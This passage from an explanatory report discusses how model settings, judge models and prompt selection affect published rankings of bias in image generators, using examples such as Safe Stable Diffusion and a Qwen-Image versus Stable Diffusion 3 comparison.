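| Safe Stable Diffusion, strong | 0.88 |
| Safe Stable Diffusion, maximum | 0.84 |

Promptist rewrites prompts to produce more attractive pictures, and adding it to Stable Diffusion 1.4 lowered the model's rank. Safe Stable Diffusion adds an extra form of guidance to version 1.5 to steer pictures away from sexual, violent and other unwanted content. Changing the strength of this guidance from medium to strong moved the model from below the middle of the ranking to near the top. With eight pictures per prompt, chance may explain some of these differences. Still, labelling all of the last four rows "Stable Diffusion 1.5" would make the ranking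 hard to understand.

Lee and colleagues also released every generated picture. Anyone who doubts the CLIP labels can therefore relabel the pictures, even those from DALL·E 2, which OpenAI has since retired.

### Judging a published ranking

A reader who fills in the form from a published paper will usually find gaps. Reuel and colleagues collected about 100,000 published results for AI models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. They looked for settings that belong to language models, such as temperature (how random a model's word choices are), so rankings of image generators could be better or worse documented. Where more than one organisation had reported a score on the same measure, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of the cases.

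The importance of a missing entry depends on what the ranking is supposed to show. If it is supposed to show what users get, the most serious omissions are the date, the model version and the access route, because without them nobody knows which product the auditor tested. A missing guidance scale hardly matters, since users of a closed service don't know it either.

For a claim about trained models, the first details to check are the guidance scale, whether prompts were revised and whether a model is distilled. If a setting is unreported, a reader can compare the published gap with how much that setting is known to change results. In the tests by Kim and colleagues described earlier, guidance changed the share of women in FLUX.2's pictures by an average of about 16 points. A five-point gap between two open models with unreported guidance scales is therefore no evidence that their training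 differed, though a 60-point gap might be if the prompts weren't revised.

For either claim, readers of a ranking need the number of pictures per prompt, as well as the shares, to calculate the intervals. They also need the number of blocked requests to calculate the bounds.

The labelling method can change a result as much as a setting can. Dai and colleagues used two models to judge whether Qwen-Image's pictures for their neutral prompts showed a stereotype. One labelled 52.5% of the pictures as stereotyped and the other 37.0%. They gave opposite labels to only 0.8% of the pictures, but the second model used "neither" much more often. Two papers that used different judges could therefore report rates 15.5 points apart for the same pictures.

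To choose their prompts, Dai and colleagues started with 4,705 scenes and kept the 1,831 in which Qwen-Image's pictures leaned toward the stereotype. This selection affected the ranking, as the average stereotype scores (on a scale from 0 to 5) show.

| Prompts | Qwen-Image | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,705 scenes | 1.62 | 1.86 |
| The 1,831 scenes kept | 3.39 | 3.15 |

Stable Diffusion's pictures were more stereotyped than Qwen-Image's across all the scenes, but less stereotyped across the scenes that the researchers kept. Such a reversal is expected when prompts are selected because one particular model does badly on them. Dai and colleagues describe the selection openly, and it suits their purpose of studying strong stereotypes, but a reader who saw only the second row would get the ranking backwards for the full set of scenes.

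The exact list of seeds is one of the least important omissions. Readers need it to reproduce individual pictures, but they can judge the ranking without it if the paper reports how many different seeds each prompt had.
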